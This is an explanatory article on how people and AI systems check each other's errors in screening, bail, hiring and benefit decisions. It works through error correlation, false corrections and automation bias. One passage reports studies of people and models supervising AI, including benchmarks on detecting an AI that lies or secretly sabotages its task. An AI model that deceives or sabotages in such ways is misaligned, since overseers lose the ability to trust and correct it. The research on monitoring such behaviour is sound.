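# Reciprocal Auditing: How People and AI Check Each Other's Errors in Decision Pipelines

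## What it means for people and AI to check each other

In reciprocal auditing, a person and an AI system judge the same case so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Hospitals, courts, benefit offices and employers use some form of it. The AI may be a neural network that reads medical images, a language model that proposes diagnoses or, in some courts, a points table that a clerk could add up by hand. The hope is that two such different judges will make fewer wrong decisions together than either makes alone, but this isn't guaranteed, because the second judge also makes errors and can lead the first to change a right answer.

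### One mammogram, four results

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK's national screening programme, which invites women between 50 and 70 every three years. Two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Suppose a hospital replaces the second reader with software, and a woman of 58 comes for her screen. The radiologist sees nothing suspicious and marks the case as normal. The software marks the same images as abnormal and draws a box around a small patch in the left breast. Because the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where further human readers look at the images and both opinions and make the final decision. They recall the woman, and a biopsy finds cancer.

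Here the radiologist was wrong and the software was right. The table shows this outcome and the three other possible ones. Its last column comes from an invented audit of 1,000 cases, which *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) uses to illustrate how a hospital might compare its clinicians with a language model.

| Result when each judges alone | If the woman has cancer | If she does not | Cases in the invented audit |
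|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Both flag the images | Both pass them as normal | 845 |
| Only the person wrong | Radiologist passes, software flags | Radiologist flags, software passes | 80 |
| Only the AI wrong | Radiologist flags, software passes | Radiologist passes, software flags | 60 |
| Both wrong | Both pass them as normal | Both flag the images | 15 |

Amoei and colleagues label the second row "rescue potential", because the model might save the clinician from these errors, and the third row "substitution risk", because the harm comes from letting the model's answer replace the clinician's. In the last row, both are wrong. If the decision is yes-or-no, they necessarily agree, so no disagreement flags the case for review. Some UK centres arbitrate every recall, including those on which both readers agree, so a shared false alarm gets another look but a shared miss does not. In diagnosis,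 two wrong judges can name different diseases, and the disagreement may prompt somebody to look again.

### What counts as an error

Filling in the table requires knowing whether the woman had cancer. The agreed way of finding out is called the reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves the phrase "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. A biopsy can serve as the standard for a woman whom the screening centre recalls, but for a woman it sends home, the standard is mostly follow-up over time. Warren and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up, so a case counted as cancer if the screen found it, if symptoms appeared before the next invitation, or if the next round of screening found it.

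The length of follow-up changes who counts as wrong. If a tumour surfaces two years after a mammogram was read as clear, that reading is a miss under long follow-up but correct under short follow-up. Follow-up alone does not show whether the tumour was visible on the original images.

A false positive is an alarm about something that is not there, such as recalling a healthy woman for more tests, and a false negative is a miss. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, and a reader recalls 8 of them along with 50 of the other 990, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is about 95%. The reader has made 52 wrong decisions, 2 misses and 50 false alarms. A reader who recalled nobody would make only 10 wrong decisions but would miss every cancer.

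An error rate alone can be badly misleading when the condition is rare. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make the same point about courts: if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity can't be assumed to hold across settings either, because, as Bossuyt and colleagues point out, they change with the kind of patient being tested and the tests those patients have already had.

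Software often produces a score, but a decision needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower cut-off means fewer misses but more false alarms, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as a question of values that data cannot settle. Two hospitals can therefore set different cut-offs for the same software, and one will flag cases that the other lets through.

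### Who checks whom

A person can check an AI's work, as when a doctor accepts or overrides its recommendation, or an AI can check a person's, as when software searches finished case files for signs of a mistake. Organisations use three main arrangements, which differ in who assesses the case first and who makes the final decision.

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a four-step cycle in which a case arrives, the AI suggests a possibly mistaken action, the person decides, and the outcome comes back as feedback. Over many rounds, the person can learn from this feedback when to trust the suggestions. The person may see the advice at the start or only after giving a provisional answer; *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these orders "AI-first" and "human-first". The psychological danger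 is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of examining the case oneself. It can also be hard to tell whether the advice helped. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that once a loan officer has decided with AI assistance, nobody can observe what the same officer would have decided without it. Unless the officer recorded an answer beforehand, nobody can tell whether the advice improved the decision or made it worse.

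The mammogram followed a different arrangement, in which the person and the AI judge separately and a third party settles disagreements. Either reader can expose the other's error. ECIBC, the European Commission's initiative on breast cancer, explains that if a centre recalls every woman whom either reader flags, specificity necessarily falls because both readers' false alarms add up. To avoid this, a third reader can review the disputed cases, or the two readers can discuss them and reach a consensus.

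Finally, a person can make a decision and an AI can review it afterwards. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a scheme of this type for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. Software flags cases that seem to contain an error, and human reviewers correct them. The simulation starts by assuming that the software flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and that reviewers fix 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. It also assumes that one flag in five is false. Where the scheme combines AI flags with ordinary review, flagged cases get no ordinary review later, so a flagged error that the reviewer fails to fix stays uncorrected.

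Some uses of AI alongside people do not involve mutual checking. In triage, which Warren and colleagues list among the possible uses in screening, the software's score determines how much human reading a case receives. People check low-risk cases less, so they have fewer chances to catch what the software missed in them.

### What a checker adds and what it spoils

Two rates describe a checker's work. The catch rate is the share of wrong first decisions that the checker puts right. The false-correction rate is the share of right first decisions that the checker turns into wrong ones. If the first decider is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the catch rate is $c$ and the false-correction rate is $f$, then the share of wrong decisions after checking is

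$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f.$$

The first term is the errors that checking misses, and the second is the errors it creates. Checking helps only if $ec$ is larger than $(1-e)f$.

If the clinician decides first in the invented audit, the clinician alone is wrong in 95 cases (80 plus the 15 shared) and right in 905. A checking process with a catch rate of 60% and a false-correction rate of 5% corrects 57 wrong decisions and spoils about 45 right ones. Wrong decisions fall only from 95 to 83, even though the process catches more than half the errors. If the false-correction rate rises to 6.5%, the process spoils about 59 right decisions and leaves 97 wrong ones, more than there were without checking. The more accurate the first decider is, the lower the false-correction rate must be for checking to help. If only 1% of first decisions are wrong, even a checker that catches every error does net harm once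 its false-correction rate passes about 1%.

A catch rate quoted without its false-correction rate is therefore close to meaningless. An alarm that goes off for every case could catch everything.

### Joint error and shared error

The joint error rate is the share of final decisions that are wrong after both the person and the AI have given their judgments. It is easy to confuse with the shared-error rate, which is the share of cases that both get wrong when each judges alone. Machine-learning researchers call the shared-error rate the double-fault rate.

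*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, distinguishes "predict", where a person or an AI produces an answer from the case information, from "decide", where somebody combines that information with the help received and settles the outcome. In these terms, the shared-error rate compares two predictions and the joint error rate scores a decision.

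In the invented audit the shared-error rate is 1.5%. The joint error rate could be any of several things, because it depends on what happens to the 140 cases in which clinician and model disagree (treating each case as a yes-or-no question):

| How disagreements end | Wrong decisions in 1,000 | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's answer always stands | 95 | 9.5% |
| A coin toss | about 85 | 8.5% |
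| The model's answer always stands | 75 | 7.5% |
| A third reader who is right in 80% of them | 43 | 4.3% |
| A third reader who is always right | 15 | 1.5% |

The two rates are equal only in the last row. If nobody checks the cases where the two judges agree, the joint error rate is at least as high as the shared-error rate and can be much higher. A low shared-error rate means that the two judges could correct each other's errors, but it isn't evidence that they do. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to run their audit twice, once with clinician and model working separately and once with clinicians using the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw a similar distinction for courts: a tool may predict well but no better than judges do, and even one that predicts better may not improve their decisions, because judges can disregard it.

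### Bail, screening and hiring

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the options as release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. A pretrial risk tool scores the chance that a released defendant will miss court or be rearrested. One prominent example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for which the organisation APPR provides guidance and training. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool awards points for nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and past missed hearings. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for the risk of a violent offence. APPR's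 *About the Public Safety Assessment* says that the score does not recommend release or detention. Each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and the judge makes the final decision after also hearing about the evidence, the defendant's family and work, and the arguments of both sides. A false positive here means detaining someone who would have come to court and not been rearrested, while a false negative means releasing someone who then misses court or is rearrested.

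In breast screening, a second reader examines the same mammogram, generally without knowing the first reader's opinion, to find cancers that a single reader would miss. AI can do this second read.

A hiring screen scores or ranks job applicants, and a recruiter uses the ranking to choose whom to interview. Liu and colleagues mention Pymetrics as one such platform. A screen can make two kinds of error: rejecting a person who would have done the job well, or advancing one who would not. These errors are hard to count because hiring has no test that can confirm a decision the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis.

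### Selective labels

A deeper difficulty in both hiring and bail is that the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge detains a defendant whom the tool scored as low risk, nobody can find out whether the judge was wrong, because the defendant cannot miss a court date from jail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this problem. The "labels" are the recorded outcomes against which researchers score predictions, and they are "selective" because they exist only for the people the judge released.

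Evidence about whether the person or the AI should have deferred is missing when the person was the stricter of the two. D'Amour encountered this gap in small loans, where human officers had approved or refused each application and the lender wanted to test an AI system on the old files. When an officer had approved a loan and the AI predicted default, the repayment record showed which of them was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Likewise, in bail, researchers can score the disagreements in which the tool was harsher than the judge, but not those in which it was more lenient.

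Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why we can't fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Judges also act on things the tool doesn't record, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo, so two defendants with identical scores may differ in exactly the respect that led the judge to jail one of them. Researchers have found partial solutions, but all of them need extra assumptions or special data.

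In breast screening, a missed cancer tends to come to light eventually because it can keep growing after the woman is sent home. When a judge wrongly detains a defendant, no one can see what the defendant would have done if released, so the judge gets no feedback from the mistake.

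## When two checkers' errors cancel and when they compound

When the right answers become known, three numbers limit what a second judge can add: how often the person is wrong when working alone, how often the AI is wrong when working alone, and how often both are wrong on the same case. Accuracy studies usually report the first two. The third can't be calculated from them, and it determines how many of each judge's errors the other could catch.

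### How often both are wrong

Suppose the person errs in a share $a$ of cases and the AI in a share $b$. If an error by one had no bearing on an error by the other, both would be wrong in a share $ab$. In general, the shared-error rate is

$$ab + \varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

Here $\varphi$ (phi) is the error correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient between two variables, one per judge, that equal 1 when that judge is wrong and 0 when the judge is right. Phi is zero when the judges' errors are independent, positive when they are wrong together more often than chance would produce, and negative when they are wrong together less often. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the same relation for one AI system auditing another, and point out that when both have the same error rate $p$, the shared-error rate rises linearly from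 $p^2$ at a phi of zero to $p$ at a phi of one, where the second judge adds nothing.

The shared-error rate cannot exceed the smaller of $a$ and $b$ or fall below the larger of zero and $a+b-1$. For example, two judges who are wrong in 70% and 60% of cases must both be wrong in at least 30%. These limits also restrict phi. In the invented hospital audit described earlier, the clinician errs in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5% and both together in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases, so Amoei and colleagues calculate that the two share 2.1 times as many errors as they would by chance. Phi is only about 0.10, and these two error rates allow values from −0.09 to 0.88.

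So a phi that looks negligible can double the shared errors. How much it matters depends heavily on how often the judges err in the first place:

| Error rate of each judge | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong if φ = 0.1 | Both wrong if φ = 0.4 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 11.1% | 17.4% | 30% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.73% | 2.15% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% | 1% |

A phi of 0.1 increases shared errors by about a quarter when both judges are mediocre, but multiplies them by eleven when both are very good. Anyone who multiplies two small error rates together to argue that a double-checked system is safe is therefore relying on independence in the case where a small departure from it increases shared errors by the largest factor.

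Shared errors also leave fewer errors that could cancel. For fixed $a$ and $b$, every additional case that both get wrong means one fewer that only the person gets wrong and one fewer that only the AI gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) work out that an ideal chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either judge has it, beats the better judge by the smaller of the two shares of cases that only one judge gets wrong. In the invented audit those shares are 8% and 6%, so an ideal chooser would cut the error rate from the model's 7.5% to 1.5%, a gain of 6 percentage points. If both judges had been wrong together on 5% of cases instead, with the same accuracy each, the best possible gain would have been 2.5 points.

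### One judge reviewing the other

When one judge reviews the other's decisions, the final error rate is $e(1-c) + (1-e)f$, as given earlier, where $e$ is the first decider's error rate, $c$ is the catch rate and $f$ is the false-correction rate. Suppose an office decides 5% of 10,000 benefit claims wrongly, then adds a check with a catch rate of 60% and a false-correction rate of 4%. The check corrects 300 of the 500 wrong decisions but wrongly changes 380 of the 9,500 right ones. This leaves 580 errors, a rate of 5.8%, so the office would have done better without the check. The check would break even at a false-correction rate of $ec/(1-e)$, or about 3.2%.

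Solving the same condition for $e$ gives the error rate above which the check is worth having, $f/(c+f)$, or 6.25% here. Applied to an office that gets 10% of its claims wrong, the identical check lowers the error rate to 7.6%. Repeating it does not help much: a second pass over the 5.8% gives about 6.1%, and further passes creep towards 6.25%. (This assumes that every pass has the same catch rate, which is generous, because the errors that survive one check are probably the harder ones to spot.)

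The errors that both judges make limit the catch rate. In the invented audit, a model that reviews the clinician's decisions can catch at most 80 of the 95 errors, or 84%, because the model is also wrong on the other 15. A hospital that accepted all the model's objections would catch those 80 errors but overturn 60 correct decisions. Its error rate would then equal the model's, because the model would in effect be making every decision. To make fewer errors than the better judge does alone, someone has to act on the correct objections and ignore the others.

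### Why errors coincide without any contact

Two judges who never see each other's answers still don't err independently, and the standard explanation comes from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems that run several separately written programs for the same job so that a fault in one doesn't have to make the whole system fail. Their key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, was that some demands on a program are harder than others.

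Let $\theta$ be the chance that a judge errs on a particular case, and let it be higher for hard cases than for easy ones. On any single case the two judges err independently, so both are wrong with probability $\theta^2$. Averaged over all cases, the shared-error rate is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the rate of shared errors we would expect if the two judges' errors were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless every case is equally hard. Shared errors therefore exceed the expected rate even though neither judge influences the other and they share no training or equipment.

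Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with a 2% chance of error for each judge, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. Each judge is then wrong in 6.8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.46% of cases. In fact both are wrong in 2.5%, more than five times as many, and nearly all of those cases are hard. The correlation between their errors (phi) is about 0.33. When the first judge errs, the chance that the second also errs rises from 6.8% to 37%, because the case is probably hard.

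A third reader of the same kind helps less than one would hope. On a yes-or-no question, sending disputes to a third reader amounts to a majority vote of three. If errors were independent, the vote would be wrong in 1.3% of cases. In this example it is wrong in 5.1%, against 6.8% for a single reader, because a majority vote doesn't improve accuracy on the hard cases, where each reader is guessing. Where each reader is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single reader. This is why Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had to derive a condition for several software versions to be a better strategy than one.

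The calculation assumes that both judges find the same cases hard, but a person and an AI might not. If both error rates stay at 6.8% but the person struggles with one tenth of the cases and the AI with a different tenth, shared errors fall to 0.23%, half of what independence would predict. The rate of shared errors therefore depends on how much the two sets of hard cases overlap, and that overlap can change as the judges improve. *The Effect of Testing* examines a similar trade-off in software, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Amoei and colleagues warn that a clinical model can likewise become more accurate on average but complement clinicians less well, if its remaining errors are increasingly ones that clinicians also make.

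### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978, separate teams write N versions of a program, the versions run in parallel, and a voting mechanism takes the majority output as correct. This costs roughly N times as much as a single program, and the extra reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

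John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption directly in an experiment reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification, and each version ran a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what the experiment did. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined the faults behind the joint failures and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce them.

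The experiment refutes the assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't show that redundancy is useless. In the worked example above, the majority vote still beat the single judge, though by far less than in the naive calculation. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code reports, language models have made it cheap to generate many versions of a program. Ghanem and Al-Bander think AI systems built on the same foundation model are in a strictly worse position than Knight and Leveson's programs, because the AI systems share components from the start, whereas the programs merely happened to fail on the same inputs.

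### Common causes

Reliability engineers measure failures of this second type with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. For example, a pump and its spare may wear out independently, but a flood stops both. The beta factor is then the fraction of one pump's failures caused by floods.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the idea to AI reviewers. In their model, a common cause makes both parties miss a fault with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise, each party misses it independently with probability $q$. Each party's overall miss rate is then $p = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q$, both miss the fault with probability $\gamma + (1-\gamma)q^2$, and the beta factor is $\gamma/p$. Suppose each party misses 5% of faults, and a common cause accounts for 2 of those percentage points, so that beta is 40%. Both then miss about 2.1% of faults, against 0.25%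 under independence, and phi is about 0.39. Adding more reviewers with the same shared parts barely helps, because the common cause alone keeps the escape rate at 2% or higher. Pairing one party with a reviewer that has the same 5% miss rate but fully independent errors would bring it down to 0.25%.

A related formula from survey sampling, $n/(1+(n-1)\varphi)$, gives the number of independent reviewers equivalent to a panel of $n$ equally correlated ones. With a phi of 0.5, even an unlimited panel is equivalent to no more than two independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would expose only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure rests on two assumed inputs, a beta of 0.90 for an AI auditor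 from the same model family and a 60% chance that the internal team reports what it finds, so it illustrates the model and is not a measurement.

A human reviewer shares no software with the AI, so an estimate based only on shared components would put the correlation between their errors at zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that this zero is an assumption, because reviewers with no components in common still miss the same hard cases. Training data may be a less visible common cause of error. Amoei and colleagues note that a language model trained largely on medical text written by people may absorb the same mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. When the reviewer and the AI work from the same file, a wrong entry in it can also mislead both.

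### Measured overlap between people and AI

Several research groups have compared people's errors with an AI's on the same cases. They generally find that the two are wrong together more often than chance would produce, but their errors overlap less than those of different AI models.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) made the largest medical comparison in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the same text of 2,133 cases that doctors had already diagnosed on an online platform. Doctors could enter one diagnosis or a ranked list, and each model listed five. An individual physician's answer omitted the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and a model's omitted it in 34% to 54%, depending on the model. When a model's answer omitted it, a physician's included it 30% to 38% of the time. The paper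 doesn't report phi, but these shares imply a value of about 0.3 for both the best and the worst model.

Groups of five physicians missed far fewer diagnoses (22%). They caught more than half of each model's misses, while the models caught 17% to 32% of the groups' misses. The implied phi is slightly higher for groups than for individuals, between 0.3 and 0.4. The difficulty model predicts such a rise, because pooling five doctors removes many of the slips that one doctor makes and another doesn't, leaving mostly the cases that are hard for everybody.

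Errors can cancel more easily in diagnosis than in yes-or-no decisions, because there are tens of thousands of possible wrong answers. A physician and a model were less likely to rank the same diagnosis first when both were wrong than they were across all cases. Two models were much more likely to make the same mistake. Because correct answers tended to agree more than wrong ones, Zöller and colleagues could raise accuracy with a weighted vote, and adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the platform's editors may favour cases with educational value over routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper bound for real practice.

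The gap between human–model and model–model overlap is wider for forged photographs. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 genuine photographs like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and used six image generators to produce 1,200 imitations. They asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell which were real. The correlation between people and any one model was 0.26 to 0.34. Between models it was 0.66 to 0.84, although the four came from three companies. All four models missed the same fake 38.8% of the time, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent.

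The explanations people and models gave suggest why their errors differ. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models called it real, and GPT-5.1 cited the natural lighting and textures. Models had the advantage on receipts. People wrongly rejected half of the genuine ones, often because of creases and warping that real receipts have, while the strongest model did better on receipts than on any other category.

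The models in this study never called a genuine photograph fake, so every error they shared with people was accepting a forgery, which is the dangerous kind of error for a court. The overall correlation does not show this asymmetry. Fakes from the same generators also tended to fool both. People caught 93% of the fakes from the easiest generator and 48.5% from the hardest, while the models caught an average of 98% and 6% of the same images. The correlation is probably an underestimate, because each image received only about two human judgments and chance variation between individuals weakens any correlation.

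Shi and colleagues reduced that noise by taking the majority or most common answer of three people. Their 3,957 questions come from tasks in supervising AI, such as checking facts, judging whether an AI's statement is deceptive, and spotting unsafe plans. Phi was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. People and Sonnet were about equally accurate, and they were both wrong on the same 22.0% of questions, compared with 13.0% if their errors had been independent. Shi and colleagues chose these tasks because models still fail on them, so the figures do not describe AI supervision in general.

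A pooled phi can also hide large differences between tasks. Shi and colleagues report results for each set of questions separately for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. These results imply a phi of about 0.5 on Liar's Bench, where the question is whether an AI is being deceptive, but only about 0.1 on SHADE-Arena, where the question is whether an AI agent is secretly sabotaging its task. SHADE-Arena has just 105 questions, so its figure is rough. Still, both sets concern deception by AI, and a supervisor who measured the overlap on one and assumed it was the same on the other would have been badly wrong.

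Even an accurate phi needs to be read alongside the error rates. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared senior and less experienced physicians with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 rare-disease cases. The model was wrong on 4 cases, and on each of them most physicians in both groups were also wrong before they saw its answers. The overlap was therefore as large as it could be, and a majority vote of either group would not have corrected any of the model's errors. Yet phi for the senior physicians is only 0.39, the maximum possible given how much their error rate differed from the model's. That is slightly below the figure in Shi and colleagues' study, where people were right on more than a third of the questions that the model got wrong. With only 4 shared errors the result is fragile, but the arithmetic holds generally. A middling phi can occur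 when people and the model could each correct many of the other's errors, or when one could correct none of the other's.

The table sets these results side by side, with the last two columns calculated from the published shares.

| Study | Person wrong | AI wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zöller and colleagues, physician and best model | 49% | 34% | about 24% | 17% | 0.3 |
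| Zöller and colleagues, physician and worst model | 49% | 54% | about 34% | 26% | 0.3 |
| Tan and colleagues, majority of people and majority of models | 25.6% | 34.0% | 15.2% | 8.7% | 0.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, three people and Sonnet | 37.5% | 34.7% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 0.4 |
| *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians and Sonnet 4.5 | 42.5% | 10% | 10% | 4.3% | 0.4 |

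The evidence from mammography is more mixed. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that both radiologists had missed in a screening programme with double reading. Amoei and colleagues cite the study as finding that lesions which are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model. But people and AI can also miss different types of lesion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 15 of 95 cancers were missed by at least one human first reader, and 8 by the AI. Seven of the AI's 8 misses were masses, and they were smaller on average than the tumours that people missed. Of the 15 cancers that people missed, only 7 were simple masses and 4 were asymmetries, whereas the AI missed no asymmetries. These counts are too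 small to establish how far human and AI misses overlap.

Low overlap between two checkers' errors leaves room for improvement, but using it requires telling which checker is right when they disagree. In Shi and colleagues' study, an ideal chooser would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers then tested computer rules that picked the person's answer or the model's according to how confident each was. Over 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than always following the better judge. The models' stated confidence and the level of agreement among the three people were both only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

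### Agreement counted twice

When two checkers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. When they agree, how strongly the second opinion confirms the first depends on how correlated their errors are. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, because healthy people are so common that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. After two flags, the chance is 83.1% if the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent.

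If the AI merely repeats the doctor's judgment, the second flag adds no information and the chance of disease stays at 6.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 among both sick and healthy patients, roughly what Shi and colleagues measured on their own tasks, two flags raise the chance to only about 12%. A doctor who assumed the flags were independent would believe that the patient very probably had the disease, even though about seven in eight such patients did not.

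Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It means treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence, and so counting that evidence twice. Amin and colleagues model it to find out when AI advice leaves a person worse off. The person estimates a quantity, such as the severity of an illness, and the loss is the average squared error of the estimate. The estimate can draw on general background knowledge, the person's own reading of the case, and the AI's reading. The precisions of these three sources, each defined as one divided by the variance, are $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$, and $T$ is their sum. The person and the AI each average clues from a common pool, and $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

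A person who neglects the overlap gives each source the weight it would deserve if it were independent. The resulting loss is

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

The first term is the loss if the sources were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which arises because the AI provides less new information and the person double counts what is shared. Without the AI, the person's loss is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$. The AI's advice increases this loss when $\lambda$ is above one half and the AI's precision is below $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$. Even a weak AI therefore helps if its advice is mostly new information, but an AI that mostly repeats what the person knows must be precise enough to make up for the double counting.

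When all three precisions are 1, the AI is exactly as good as the person, who has a loss of 0.5 when working alone. The AI's advice lowers that loss to 0.433 if 45% of its clues overlap with the person's, but raises it to 0.522 if 85% overlap. Even at 85%, the AI contributes some new information, and a person who allowed correctly for the overlap could have used it to reach a loss of about 0.48, so the harm comes entirely from how the person combines the two opinions. With these values for background knowledge and the person's own precision, once $\lambda$ passes 0.75, no level of AI ability lets the assisted person do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

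The model assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are and misjudge only the overlap. It leaves out other mistakes, such as giving the AI's advice too little weight out of distrust. In experiments that Amin and colleagues draw on, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that people systematically neglect correlation when they combine information from several sources. But the size of $\lambda$ in medicine or any other field is still unknown, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring it to future research. The phi values above cannot be used as values of $\lambda$, because they describe right and wrong answers, while $\lambda$ describes the evidence behind a numerical estimate.

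The model also gives a reason to doubt that better AI alone will reduce the overlap. If an AI improves by drawing more clues from the same pool of records, it picks up new and familiar clues in roughly constant proportions, so $\lambda$ hardly changes. But $\lambda$ does change when the AI gains access to a different kind of evidence, such as a new sensor, or when people shift their attention to things the AI can't observe. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate what is new in the AI's advice from what the person already knows.

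## Why people accept wrong AI advice

Human and AI errors seem to overlap least when each judges alone. Once a person sees the AI's answer, they can adopt its mistakes, and errors that would have cancelled out no longer do. This is automation bias. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea to aviation research.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, software marks harmless tissue and the radiologist recalls a healthy woman. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the software didn't prompt them, as when it leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist passes the images as normal. Complacency is a related habit that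 starts earlier. Because the machine is usually right, the person searches less carefully and may never find the evidence that it is wrong this time.

When an AI advises and a person decides, both kinds of error lower the person's catch rate, and so does complacency. Deferring to the AI does harm only when the AI is wrong, and those are the only cases where a check can help. Overall accuracy can hide this harm. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a careful person would correct 40 of them without changing any right answers. If deference cuts the corrections to 20, the catch rate halves and wrong decisions triple from 10 to 30, but overall accuracy falls only from 99% to 97%.

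### Prompts that helped some readers and hindered others

Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton, at City University London, applied reliability engineering to this problem. They treated the mammogram reader and the software as two components of one system and asked how often the reader fails when the software has failed. They started from a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Fifty professionals read 180 cases twice, once with the marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

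The software had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to study how readers respond to a miss. So for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. For 20 of the cancers, the software had marked either nothing or the wrong place. They kept the set similar to the trial's in other ways, because readers who noticed the extra failures might have become more careful. Twenty readers who saw the marks found only 52% of the cancers.

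To test whether that was simply because the cancers were hard to see, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. A difference in overall skill between the groups might explain part of the gap, but it would not obviously explain why the gap was concentrated where the software had failed.

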